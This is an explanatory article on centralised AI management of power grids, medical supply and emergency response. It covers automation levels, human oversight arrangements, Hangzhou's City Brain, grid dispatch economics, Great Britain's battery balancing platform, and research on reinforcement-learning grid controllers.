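# Centralised AI Management of Power Grids, Medical Supply and Emergency Response: Efficiency and Human Control

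## What would it mean for one AI system to run power, medical supplies and emergency response?

Centralised AI management of essential services is the idea that one computer system should make the operating decisions for the electricity grid, the distribution of medical goods and the response to emergencies. Supporters expect less waste and a faster, better coordinated response when something goes wrong, while critics expect people to lose the ability to steer, correct or remove such a system. The ambition is older than modern AI. Chile's Project Cybersyn was an attempt in the early 1970s to guide a nationalised economy from one operations room. Algorithms already do much of the routine work within each service, but joining the services under one system is new.

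Suppose a heatwave. At four in the afternoon, in a region of two million people, air conditioning has pushed demand for electricity above what the power plants can deliver. The regional vaccine store must stay between 2 and 8 °C. Ambulance calls have doubled since noon. Within the first hour somebody has to decide:

- which power plants raise their output, and whether a neighbouring grid can sell any electricity;
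- whether to start load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some electricity users to save the rest of the grid, and which districts go dark first;
- whether the vaccine store switches to its generator, how long the fuel will last, and whether the stock should move before it warms;
- which hospitals get the intravenous fluids in the regional warehouse;
- which callers get an ambulance now, and which wait;
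- whether to borrow crews from the next region and open public cooling centres.

Today, people in different organisations make these decisions. Engineers in the grid operator's control room set each plant's output (grid dispatch) and order any load shedding. Local distribution companies then choose which circuits to switch off, usually from a list they wrote beforehand. Health ministries and their supply agencies, hospitals and wholesalers manage medical supplies such as vaccines and fluids. Staff at the emergency call centre send crews to calls (emergency dispatch). A disaster agency steps in when an event is too large for any one of these organisations to handle.

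Decisions about power, medical supplies and emergency response can conflict. The circuit that is easiest to cut may feed the vaccine store, and ambulances cross a district more slowly when the traffic lights are out. The engineer choosing the circuit may not know either fact. Most of the case for a single system is based on this lack of shared information.

### How automated, how central, how many sectors

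People who propose that AI should "run" these services tend to settle three questions together: how much a machine should do without a person, how far to centralise decisions (make them in one place for many sites or organisations), and how many sectors one system should cover.

Automation, central control and coverage of several sectors need not go together. A substation relay that disconnects a few streets when the grid becomes unstable is fully automatic but local. A national control room where engineers give orders by telephone is highly centralised but hardly automated. An emergency centre where police, fire and utility managers work together covers several sectors but may automate nothing. A finding that software reacts faster than people is therefore a reason to automate some actions, perhaps with local equipment, but it is little help in deciding whether the same software should also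 distribute vaccines.

A single AI system, in the strict sense, is one decision-making system, under one operator, whose outputs govern several sectors. If the grid operator, the health ministry and the ambulance service each licensed a copy of the same model, they would not have a single system in this sense, because each would still make its own decisions and could switch off its own copy. Like a single system, this arrangement would risk common-cause failure, in which several services fail together because they share a component, a supplier or an error. But no copy could trade off ambulance response times against electricity supply. Only a system with authority over both could do that, and somebody would have to grant it that authority. Giving a system authority to act without a person approving each action is called delegation, and it comes in degrees.

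### Levels of automation

The usual scale for those degrees of automation comes from research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles and manipulators on the seabed and set out ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without any human input.

Some important work in grid control rooms is still near the bottom of that scale. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a power line is overloaded, engineers have few automated decision aids and look for remedies manually, using simulations and their own experience. The paper, whose authors include staff of European grid operators and railways, also describes GridOptions, which it calls the first AI-based decision-support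 tool in a transmission operator's control room. GridOptions shows engineers a range of options with the evidence for and against each. The table places both cases on the scale; the examples from level 4 upwards are illustrations.

| Level | What the machine does | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: a person decides and acts | An engineer works out by hand how to relieve an overloaded line |
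| 2–3 | Offers all the options, or a short list | GridOptions sets out several remedies with evidence on each |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Software proposes less output from one plant and more from another |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The engineer accepts, and the software sends the new settings to the plants |
| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in a fixed time | Software will reconnect a line in five minutes if nobody objects |
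| 7 | Acts, then informs a person | A relay sheds load, and an alarm appears in the control room |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs a person only on request, or only when its own program selects the event | A controller adjusts a battery every few seconds and keeps a log |
| 10 | Decides and acts regardless of people | A grid controller that accepts no instructions: a thought experiment |

Levels 4 to 6, in the middle of the table, may be less safe than they look. A person nominally decides, but people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. An engineer who has approved two hundred sound suggestions in a month may not read the next one closely. GridOptions avoids giving operators a single recommendation to accept or reject, partly for this reason.

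A single automation level for a whole system is also too coarse. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each of these four stages can have its own level. In the heatwave, meters report demand with no human help and software forecasts the evening peak, but an engineer alone chooses which district loses power, and a remote-controlled switch then cuts it. Neither "automated" nor "manual" describes that grid accurately. The third stage, choosing the action, usually matters most for human control, though a person who relies on a machine's analysis to choose depends on the machine more than that stage's level suggests.

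Policy discussions commonly use three broad terms for human control. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody does either. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match these arrangements to infrastructure tasks. They leave people out of the loop for millisecond load balancing, because nobody could react in time. They keep a person on the loop for predictive maintenance, and in the loop for restoring service after a failure, where a mistake can do serious harm. For crises they add a fourth arrangement, the human in command, in which people set the goals, the safety limits and the points at which the system must refer a decision to them. A real system would use several of these arrangements at once and switch between them. A proposal to put "a human in the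 loop" of a whole grid is therefore very vague unless it specifies which actions a person must approve.

### Four kinds of software

The term "AI" is also imprecise, because it covers types of system that behave and fail differently. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed American federal reports on AI in critical infrastructure for *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, and often could not tell which type a report meant. For example, an Energy Department summary discussed AI-directed control of energy infrastructure without specifying the kind of model.

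The simplest kind of system follows fixed rules. For example, a rule might disconnect certain circuits if the frequency of a 50-hertz grid drops below 49 hertz. Engineers can check such rules line by line, but the system can't respond to a situation that no rule covers.

Mathematical optimisation minimises a quantity within a set of limits. In the dispatch of power plants, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the outputs of each plant, and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are their costs per unit. In its simplest form, the task is to minimise *c*₁*p*₁ + *c*₂*p*₂ + … while total output equals demand, no plant exceeds its capacity and no line carries more than its limit. A solver can often prove that no cheaper solution exists, but the proof holds only for the numbers entered. If the demand figure is wrong, the solver finds the cheapest way to meet that figure rather than actual demand.

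Machine learning finds patterns in data, such as how demand has varied with temperature, and uses them to produce estimates that are not guaranteed to be correct. One branch, reinforcement learning, trains a system by rewarding it according to the results of its actions. This training usually takes place in simulation because mistakes on a real grid could black out a city.

A language-model agent is a large language model that plans steps and uses software tools to carry them out. If asked to find 300 megawatts before six o'clock, it might check the state of the grid, run the optimiser and draft the orders. In October 2024, Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI, which includes language models, in the equipment that monitors and controls physical infrastructure. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review, describes a shift in power-systems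 research from models that forecast or optimise towards agents that interpret plain-language requests, call outside solvers and manage tasks of many steps. It also finds new kinds of failure where language, tools and grid operations interact. An agent can misread a request and then give the wrong problem to an optimiser that works perfectly. Research on such agents is also still far from a control room allowing one to operate switches.

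### Does such a system exist?

As of October 2026, there is no public sign that any government or company runs one AI system across power, medical supplies and emergency response, or has announced a plan to. Two programmes are close enough to be worth examining.

The older system is City Brain in Hangzhou, a Chinese city of more than twelve million people. It began as a way to manage traffic using Alibaba's cloud computing. Liao (2018), in *AliCloud Extends Smart City Platform to Emergency Services in Hangzhou*, reported a second version that supported police and firefighters and covered 420 square kilometres. By the next summer the city was adding nine more uses, and the system had spread to parking and medical treatment, according to eHangzhou's *Hangzhou's smart city solution expands application scenarios* (2019). A 2020 city ordinance legally defined City Brain as a digital system and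 urban infrastructure, and made data sharing between departments compulsory.

The fullest account is by Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025*, a report for the United Nations' housing and cities agency. They write that City Brain now combines data from more than 50 departments and has more than ten AI agents. They credit it with cutting the average time for police to reach and resolve a traffic accident from about 20 minutes to under 5. These figures come from an insider, since Wang started the City Brain project.

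Their case study covers traffic, parking, policing, tourism and dealings with government offices. The platform it describes doesn't set a power plant's output or decide where medicines go. In the chapter on the future, they say a mature system will monitor and optimise electricity, water and land in real time. Their roadmap runs from single uses, through linked uses, to a last phase called City Intelligence, in which one citywide system allocates resources. That phase is the closest thing in print to the single system, but it is still a goal. According to Envisioning's *Hangzhou City Brain 3.0*, an unofficial summary, the 2025 version coordinates emergency response across departments and monitors underground utility networks for signs of road collapse, though such monitoring would not amount to running a power grid.

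A City Brain project in Kuala Lumpur also planned to connect emergency dispatch, ambulance calls, traffic command and traffic lights to find the quickest route for emergency vehicles, according to an article on the website of ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. This links the services, but only for a narrow purpose. The examples from both cities show how much data services can share while separate bodies still make their own decisions.

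In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates cabinet announced a broader but vaguer plan to move half of federal government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", in the words of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology, which gives them a reason to delegate early. But the plan goes ministry by ministry and names no common system for electricity, medicines and emergencies. The first four agents, which Dubai Media Office reported the following month, handle procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support.

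Research also divides this work among separate systems. The survey *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) classes energy management under environmental sustainability and emergency response under public safety, as separate fields with separate systems. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) outlines an ambitious design for responding to earthquakes and industrial accidents, with one agent for logistics and others for assessing damage in the field. Even in this design, each organisation keeps its own boundaries, the lead agency's system only links to those of its partners, and people make the high-stakes decisions.

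Most of the evidence on what a single system could do comes from studies of one sector at a time, and combining their results may not show how such a system would perform. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared electricity, railways and air traffic and found that the decisions had much in common, but the consequences were specific to each domain. The closest match was between railways and air traffic. A method that works on the grid may well work for ambulances too, but its safety would have to be shown separately in ambulance services.

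### What human control consists of

Human control here means people's practical ability to set a system's goals, understand its actions, overrule it in time and replace it. A system can take away one of these abilities without affecting another, so each needs its own test.

Setting the system's goals becomes harder as it takes on more sectors. An optimiser for the heatwave might minimise *a*·*E* + *b*·*V* + *c*·*T*, where *E* is the electricity that users went without, *V* the number of spoiled vaccine doses and *T* the minutes of ambulance delay. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are moral judgements expressed as numbers. With *b* at 2 and *c* at 10, the system will let four doses spoil to save one minute, but not six. Nobody has to write down that exchange rate today, because no single office holds both the vaccine and ambulance budgets, but a single system needs one, whether it is debated in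 a parliament or simply entered by a contractor.

Understanding the system means that the people responsible can find out why it cut power to one district and not another, soon enough to use the answer. An engineer on shift cannot use a log that takes experts a month to decode, though it may help a later inquiry.

An override is a person's decision to reject or reverse what the system proposes or does. European law already requires some human oversight of high-risk systems, but an override works only if there is enough time for it. An engineer can stop a power cut planned for ten minutes from now, but a relay trips in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to intervene, so people have to control it in advance by setting its threshold. Bounded autonomy extends that approach to more capable machines, which act alone within limits they cannot change.

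Replacing the system depends on the fallback, meaning the people, procedures and equipment that keep a service running when the system is off. In the heatwave, that would be the vaccine store's generator, the distribution company's own list of circuits, and call-centre staff who can still send crews with a map and a radio. Sharma and Pursiainen accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control from it in time. Taking control in time requires people who still know how to do the job.

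## How much of the power grid do central algorithms already run?

In 1962 PJM, then a pool of electricity companies in the eastern United States, installed its first online computer to control power plants. By 1968 it had an energy management system, the software that lets a control room monitor a whole transmission network in real time. Central automation of the grid therefore long predates modern machine learning, but it has never covered everything. A grid stores very little electricity itself, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Engineers have divided the work of balancing them according to how quickly each part must be done.

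### From milliseconds to the day ahead

| Time scale | What happens | Local or central | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protective relays disconnect a faulty line | Local, in the substation | Choose the settings beforehand and reconnect the line afterwards |
| Seconds | Frequency response: plants and batteries adjust their output as the grid's frequency moves | Local, at each plant | Decide beforehand how much spare capacity to hold |
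| Seconds or less | Automatic load shedding cuts off some users | Local, usually under a plan for the whole grid | Choose the circuits and thresholds beforehand and restore supply afterwards |
| Every few seconds | Automatic generation control corrects the remaining error | Central | Suspend it, or remove a plant from it and telephone the orders |
| About every five minutes | Economic dispatch sets each plant's output at the lowest total cost | Central | Exclude a plant, change a line limit and run the program again |
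| The day before | Scheduling settles which plants will be running, hour by hour | Central | Review the plan for hours and order extra plants to start |

When a tree falls on a power line, the current jumps, and a relay that measures it signals a circuit breaker to open, usually within about a tenth of a second. Sending this decision to a distant control centre would add little except delay, and the line would lose its protection whenever communications failed.

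Frequency response is local for a different reason. When a power plant fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly and the frequency of the whole grid falls. Any plant can therefore detect the shortage from its own connection, without a message from the centre. On a 50-hertz grid, a plant with spare capacity is commonly set to raise its output by 4% of its total capacity for every 0.1 hertz drop in frequency, which is 20 megawatts (MW) for a 500 MW plant. If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut off districts in steps.

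Frequency response stops the fall, but it leaves the frequency below its target, and neighbouring areas may be exporting power that they never agreed to sell. Automatic generation control, which grid operators use across North America and continental Europe, deals with both problems from the centre. In its simplest form, the computer calculates an error for its area:

error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + *B* × (actual frequency − target frequency)

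Here *B* is the number of megawatts by which the area's plants respond to a change of one hertz. If *B* is 1,000 and the frequency is 0.02 hertz too low, the frequency term is −20 MW. If a plant inside the area has failed and exports are 100 MW below schedule, the error is −100 − 20 = −120, so the computer raises output by 120 MW. If the failure is in a neighbouring area, the area's plants have already responded by exporting an extra 20 MW. The error is then 20 − 20 = 0, so the computer makes no change and the neighbour has to correct the shortfall. Engineers could automate this step so early largely because two measurements, exports and frequency, are enough to assign responsibility correctly.

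Day-ahead scheduling is a much larger calculation. A big steam plant may need many hours to warm up, so somebody has to decide a day ahead which plants will be available for the evening peak. Each plant is on or off in each hour, so ten plants over 24 hours give 2²⁴⁰ combinations, a number with 73 digits. Solvers eliminate most of these without trying them, and can usually put a limit on how much more their schedule would cost than the cheapest possible one.

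Local devices such as relays take the fastest actions on the grid, while slower decisions are made centrally. A single AI system would therefore be used mostly for dispatch and scheduling, where people still have minutes or hours to object. There would be little reason to replace the relays, and they are worth keeping because they still work when the central system fails.

### Economic dispatch with two areas

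The simplified dispatch problem in the previous section gave each plant a fixed cost per unit. In practice, the cost of one more unit (the marginal cost) rises with output, because operators use the cheapest plants first. For example, two areas might each need 1,000 MW. If *P* is an area's output in megawatts, the marginal cost is 10 + 0.02*P* dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh) in area A and 10 + 0.06*P* in area B. Adding up the marginal costs from zero output gives total hourly costs of 10*P* + 0.01*P*² dollars in A and 10*P* + 0.03*P*² in B.

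A central operator then has to solve this problem:

- minimise (10*P*ₐ + 0.01*P*ₐ²) + (10*P*ᵦ + 0.03*P*ᵦ²);
- keep supply equal to demand, so that *P*ₐ + *P*ᵦ = 2,000;
- keep the flow between the areas within the line's limit, so that *P*ₐ is no more than 1,000 plus that limit.

| | Output of A | Output of B | Marginal cost in A and B | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each area on its own | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | $30 and $70 | $60,000 |
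| Joint dispatch, no line limit | 1,500 MW | 500 MW | $40 and $40 | $50,000 |
| Joint dispatch, 200 MW line | 1,200 MW | 800 MW | $34 and $58 | $53,600 |

When each area runs alone, the last unit costs 70 dollars in B and 30 in A, so moving production from B to A saves money. The saving on each further unit shrinks as A's marginal cost rises and B's falls, and it reaches zero when both are 40 dollars. At that point A is sending 500 MW to B, and the two areas together spend a sixth less than when each ran alone.

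A 200 MW line carries 40% of that flow but delivers 64% of the saving, because the first megawatts moved replace the most expensive production. The remaining gap of 24 dollars between the marginal costs is what one more megawatt of line capacity would save each hour. Many electricity markets build this difference into their prices, so power costs more on the congested side of a line.

The calculation doesn't show who gets the 10,000 dollars. If each area pays all its plants the marginal cost, as wholesale markets roughly do, unlimited joint dispatch raises the price in A from 30 to 40 dollars, and A's customers pay more. In B the price falls from 70 to 40, and the plant owners' hourly earnings above running costs drop from 30,000 dollars to 7,500. The economist Catherine Hausman estimated that four firms in the American markets she studied would together have lost 1.6 billion dollars of net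 revenue in 2022 if those markets had been integrated. She links some of these firms to reported obstruction of new power lines. Joint dispatch that lowers the cost of the whole system can therefore still hurt firms that have the power to resist it.

### How much central dispatch has saved

The worked example starts from no trade, so it exaggerates what real areas can gain. Electricity companies in the United States had traded with one another for decades before central markets arrived, mostly through bilateral deals (contracts between one buyer and one seller). The best evidence on what central dispatch added comes from two studies of the switch to central markets.

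*Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala, 2022) is the broader study. Different parts of the country moved to market dispatch at different times between 1999 and 2012. Cicala collected hourly data on demand and on each generator's costs, capacity and output. He then compared the change in costs in areas where a market had started with the change over the same period in areas where it had not (difference-in-differences). Markets cut production costs by 5%. Electricity traded between areas rose by 25%, the gains from that trade rose by 55%, and the cost of running plants when cheaper ones were available fell by 16%.

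A saving of five per cent on a national fuel bill is large, and Cicala (2017) put it at 3 billion dollars a year in a working paper. But that version estimated that the gains from trade rose by only 20%, on a 10% increase in traded electricity. Over five years of revision, the direction of the result stayed the same but the size of the trade effect more than doubled, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The estimate also averages very different cases. As Cicala points out, some areas already had power pools before their markets opened and others had only bilateral trade, and the new markets did not all follow the same rules.

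Mansur and White (2008), in *Market Organization and Efficiency in Electricity Markets*, studied PJM's 2004 expansion, when a large region switched abruptly from bilateral trade to PJM's central auction. Economic theory gave no clear prediction of the result. Using detailed data on prices, quantities and production costs, they found that the switch made the market substantially more efficient, and that the gains far exceeded the cost of implementing it. A plausible explanation is that two companies negotiating a deal can't easily tell how much capacity everyone else's deals have left on the lines, whereas a central auction handles all the offers and line limits together. The rapid switch makes the before-and-after comparison cleaner than most, but the study covers only one region joining one well-established operator.

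Both studies support central coordination over a wide area, which is part of the case for a single system. Neither measures the value of a better algorithm, because the markets brought competition and public prices along with central dispatch, and the utilities outside them had computers too. Both studies also cover only electricity, where every offer has a price in dollars per megawatt-hour.

Central dispatch is not universal, even in the United States. When Cicala's paper appeared in 2022, the American Economic Association noted in a summary that engineers at local balancing authorities still decided how to run the plants producing about a quarter of the country's electricity. These authorities match supply and demand in each area.

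### Batteries and the Open Balancing Platform in Great Britain

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances Great Britain's grid partly by paying plants and batteries to raise or lower their output at short notice. One instruction to a large gas plant might deliver 300 MW, but the same amount from 20 MW batteries takes fifteen instructions. NESO's control room took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, according to its director of system operations, Craig Dyke, in *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*. That averages about one every 13 seconds.

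In December 2023 NESO launched the Open Balancing Platform, software that prepares such instructions in bulk. NESO groups the units it can call on into zones, mainly to divide the work among engineers. In the platform's original design, an older algorithm calculates the cheapest output for the whole country and gives each zone a target. The platform then finds the cheapest combination of batteries or small plants that meets the target for its zone, and drafts the instructions. Utility Week reported that an engineer can send the whole batch, or remove some units and run the program again. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, except that the engineer approves dozens of actions with one click.

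The platform saves a lot of labour. In one example from NESO's *Balancing Programme Event* (2025), a presentation to the industry, a task that needed 600 clicks on the older systems took seven. In March 2024 NESO added a faster mode that produces a set of battery instructions in under ten seconds when the frequency needs immediate correction. During 2025 NESO extended the platform to wind farms and other units, and scheduled an optimiser for December that would recalculate the whole country's dispatch every five minutes.

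NESO itself estimates that bulk dispatch brings benefits of £66 million a year. Dyke also reports that the volume of electricity NESO calls on from batteries has grown by more than 1,000% since the launch. But the number of batteries grew as well, so not all of the increase is due to the software.

### How often staff depart from the cheapest choice

There seems to be no public count of how often engineers change or reject the platform's proposals. In September 2024, early in the platform's use, engineers were adjusting its advice by hand, according to NESO's *Answers to your questions*. They had also been estimating battery targets themselves because the older algorithm gave them none.

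The closest published measure is the skip rate. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as an instruction to one unit when a cheaper alternative was available. Suppose the control room needs 5 MWh, and eleven units offer 1 MWh each. If it accepts the first, second, fifth, sixth and ninth cheapest offers, it has skipped the third and fourth, which are two of the five cheapest megawatt-hours, so the skip rate is 40%.

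According to Dyke, the overall rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% that December. It was 31% in NESO's monthly report for April (NESO, 2026) but had risen to 39% in its July report (NESO, 2026). From the summer, the calculation was due to include new data on how much energy batteries hold, which may make the later figures less comparable.

ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the average skip rate for batteries alone fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) is less favourable. Modo, which analyses the market for battery investors, found that batteries offered more than twice as much volume in the summer of 2026 as in the previous summer, but NESO accepted almost exactly the same amount. The two findings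 can both be true, because they cover different months and the share of offers that NESO accepts will halve if offers double while the need for them stays the same. But July's higher overall rate gives Modo's complaint some support.

A skip rate above 30% mostly has causes other than engineers overruling a machine. Skips would occur even if an engineer accepted every batch unchanged, because a cheap battery in one zone can stand idle while a more expensive plant in another zone meets that zone's target. NESO tested 25 possible causes and published the results in *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*. The division of work between zones had a strong effect, which on NESO's scale generally means more than two percentage points on the skip rate or more than 5% of the volume involved. The platform's own characteristics and the older algorithm's advice each had a moderate effect. Engineers' personal discretion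 had a weak effect, although NESO warns that this part of the analysis has clear limitations.

Some skips are also good decisions. For example, NESO can pay a battery on the congested side of a power line not to export, but the battery stays charged, so half an hour later its owner tries to sell the same electricity and NESO has to pay again. Choosing the cheapest action in each period can therefore cost more over the afternoon. An engineer who foresees this may choose a more expensive plant at the start, but NESO's method assesses each five-minute period separately, so it counts this as a skip. In January, NESO estimated that the skip rate could not fall below about 21% and proposed a temporary target of around 30% (*Dispatch Transparency Forum*, 2026).

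The same analysis put the cost of skips during 2025 at about £2.9 million a month, or 3.5% of what NESO spent on energy balancing in this market. NESO considers even that too high, because the calculation assumes perfect foresight. The control room often departs from strict price order, but the alternatives it skips are usually only a little cheaper.

It is much harder to find out why an engineer made a particular choice. Researchers on a NESO project to explain dispatch decisions concluded that examining them directly would be impractical, slow and expensive because there are so many, according to the Energy Networks Association's website. They plan instead to train models to predict the control room's instructions, then see which factors influence the predictions most. Human decisions in a busy control room can therefore be as hard to explain as a machine's.

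### The conditions that grid automation relies on

Central algorithms have worked well on the grid partly because its physics is well understood and errors show up quickly. Before changing one plant's output, engineers can calculate how the change will alter the flow on every line. If a dispatch program underestimates demand, the frequency drops within seconds and local equipment starts to respond, whatever the program had forecast. Blackouts still happen, but for these reasons one wrong number at the centre rarely does much damage by itself.

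The tasks are also narrow. A relay compares a few measurements with its settings, and a dispatch program minimises a cost in dollars or pounds within limits that engineers have supplied. Neither has to trade off electricity against vaccines. Their record is therefore good evidence for automating similar tasks, but much weaker evidence for giving broader jobs to learned controllers or language-model agents.

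The remaining safeguard is staff who can intervene, and the growing number of small units is making their job harder. At its January forum, NESO warned that operators will soon face more complexity than they can handle without help, and presented plans to prepare the control room's data for AI tools.

NESO planned to change how its engineers intervene in the grid from April 2026. According to Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026*, engineers would set the limits for a congested part of the network, and an optimiser would choose among the batteries and plants within it. The optimiser would have a modest form of bounded autonomy, and engineers would choose fewer individual units themselves.

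## Can AI run a grid better than today's software and operators?

On small simulated grids, AI controllers can keep the power on for weeks when doing nothing would cause a failure within days. On larger simulated grids, they still fail often. The best-documented AI tools for real control rooms only advise engineers. No public trial seems to have compared a learned controller with engineers on a live transmission network.

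Most research on learned controllers concerns a task outside ordinary economic dispatch: changing how the network's lines connect to each other.

### Rerouting power through substations

When a line is overloaded, engineers can pay one plant to produce less and another to produce more (redispatch), or they can reroute the power. In many substations, each line, generator and group of customers can connect to either of two metal bars, called busbars. Dividing the connections between the two busbars, instead of keeping them all on one, turns the substation from one junction into two and changes the routes power takes across the network. This is called changing the topology, and it costs almost nothing because the equipment is already there, although specialists disagree about how often the switches can operate without wearing out.

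Finding the best topology for a grid is difficult because there are so many possible arrangements. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a substation with four lines, two generators and one load. These seven connections have two possible positions each, which gives 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. Half are mirror images of the other half, and excluding a few more leaves 55. A single substation in a larger network can have more than 65,000, and a change at one substation alters the flows at others. According to the same paper, there is still no practical way to calculate the best topology for a large network.

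Engineers therefore rely heavily on experience. An operator could need months of study to learn a different part of the grid, according to *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), a paper from RTE, the French transmission operator. Software has more room to improve on current practice here than in dispatch, where solvers already find solutions close to the cheapest.

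### The Learning to Run a Power Network contests

RTE began a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network in 2019 to encourage research on this problem. Entrants wrote programs to operate a simulated grid, and many trained them by reinforcement learning. The 2020 contest attracted more than 300 participants, according to Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*. Each step represented five minutes:

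1. The program received the complete state of the grid, including the flow on every line, production and consumption at every point, and how long any line had been out of service.
2. It could test an action in the simulator first, as an engineer would, but future demand and faults remained uncertain.
3. It then did nothing, switched a line, rearranged a substation or changed the output of power plants. There were more than 70,000 switching actions to choose from, and 40 adjustable quantities for production.
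4. The simulator calculated the new flows. A line that stayed overloaded for too long disconnected, which pushed its power onto other lines and could start a cascade.

A program could not act on the same equipment too often and had to wait a few hours before reconnecting a failed line. The run ended after a week or as soon as any customers lost power.

The organisers scored each run by its operating cost. On their scale, −100 meant an immediate blackout, 0 meant matching a program that did nothing, 80 meant finishing the week, and 100 meant finishing it with costs a further 20% lower.

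This score decided the ranking, but entrants could choose a different reward for training. The reward in RL2Grid, a later set of tests built on the same simulator, has three parts:

reward = *α* × survival + *β* × line capacity + *η* × cost

The survival term rewards every step that the grid keeps running. The line capacity term rises with the spare capacity on the lines and becomes negative when they are overloaded. The cost term is zero or negative. With a large *η*, training favours a controller that leaves lines more heavily loaded to avoid paying for redispatch.

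The first contest, in 2019, used a network of only 14 substations and 20 lines. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), the organisers' paper, concluded that real-time control of topology was feasible but an important gap remained between the entries and the best possible result.

The 2020 contest used larger networks and had two tracks. In one, an opponent program disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable energy differed from the training data. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. The organisers' expert system, which relied on programmed knowledge of the grid, scored about 25 on the first track. Baidu's lead is impressive, especially for a team with little experience of electricity. But the winning program failed to finish some of the 24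 test weeks, since every completed week earned at least 80 points and its average was only 59.

The 2020 results are also weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than they appear. All ten leading teams on each track tested actions in the simulator before choosing one. One of the top five programs used no machine learning and only simulated actions from a list prepared in advance, according to *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024).

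In 2021 the organisers let the program raise an alarm when it risked failure, and it scored more if it identified which of three areas was in trouble (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). This is closer to how a control room might use such a program, since an engineer warned in time can still take over. The 2022 winner planned several actions ahead, and the 2023 winner combined reinforcement learning with hand-written rules.

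### Results since 2025

RL2Grid made these tests harder and more uniform. Marchesini and colleagues developed it with grid operators from France, Britain and Germany, and extended each run from a week to a month. They tested standard learning algorithms, including PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts a controller in small steps towards actions that earned more reward. They then added one of two simple rules. Under the first, the controller does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. The second includes the first and also returns the grid to its normal topology when the danger has passed, as human operators usually prefer.

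Two studies from 2026 tried more elaborate additions. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, a program developed for board games. When a line gets close to its limit, their controller simulates an action, runs the simulation forward to the next dangerous moment and tries another action there. It builds a tree of possible action sequences and prefers the one that keeps the grid running longest. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) trained a second model to predict the worst overload after each possible action, and used it to give their controller a shortlist of actions.

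The table shows the average share of the test period that each controller survived. Test periods and conditions differ between rows, so only the last two columns within each row can be fairly compared.

| Study | Simulated network | Test period | PPO alone | With search, rules or risk prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zetto and colleagues | 14 substations | 28 days | 40% | 98% |
| Marchesini and colleagues | 14 substations | One month | 74% | 99% |
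| Marchesini and colleagues | 36 substations, random line failures | One month | 6% | 29% |
| Marchesini and colleagues | 118 substations, random line failures | One month | 4% | 28% |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 14 substations | 7 days | 83% | 100% |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 36 substations | 7 days | 69% | 88% |
| Dogoulis and Cordy | 118 substations, deliberate line failures | 7 days | 6% | 22% |

In every row, adding search, rules or predictions improved on plain PPO. Learning alone can do worse than taking no action. In Zetto's test, a program that never acted lasted almost three days on average, while an older learning algorithm lasted about seven hours. The tree search survived 90% of the period without any learned guidance. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in the search and in physics-based rules than in the learned part.

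The comparison of rewards is also relevant to any system with several goals. The simplest reward, which gave 1 point for each step that the grid kept running and 0 for a failure, worked best. A reward that combined four goals, including cost and spare line capacity, reduced average survival from 98% to 56%. Optimising for the added goals seems to have come at the expense of survival. One experiment on a small grid can't show that the same would happen if one reward covered electricity, vaccines and ambulances, but it is a reason to test for it.

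On the two smaller networks, Dogoulis and Cordy compared their learned controller with a brute-force program that simulated every available action one step ahead and took the best. The controller matched the program's reward on the 14-substation network. On the 36-substation network, it reached about 95% of the program's reward in roughly a two-hundredth of the computing time. But brute force took only 0.18 seconds per step, and a step lasts five minutes. The controller's speed would be a practical advantage only on much larger networks, where each simulation takes longer and there are far more actions to try.

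On the largest network Dogoulis and Cordy tested, a version of the 2023 contest winner kept the grid running for 36% of the week, compared with 22% for their new controller. The winner's designers had tailored it to that network, and adapting it to another would take a great deal of computation. The new controller could take only one action at a time, although the test allowed several, and its evaluation covered just five unseen weeks.

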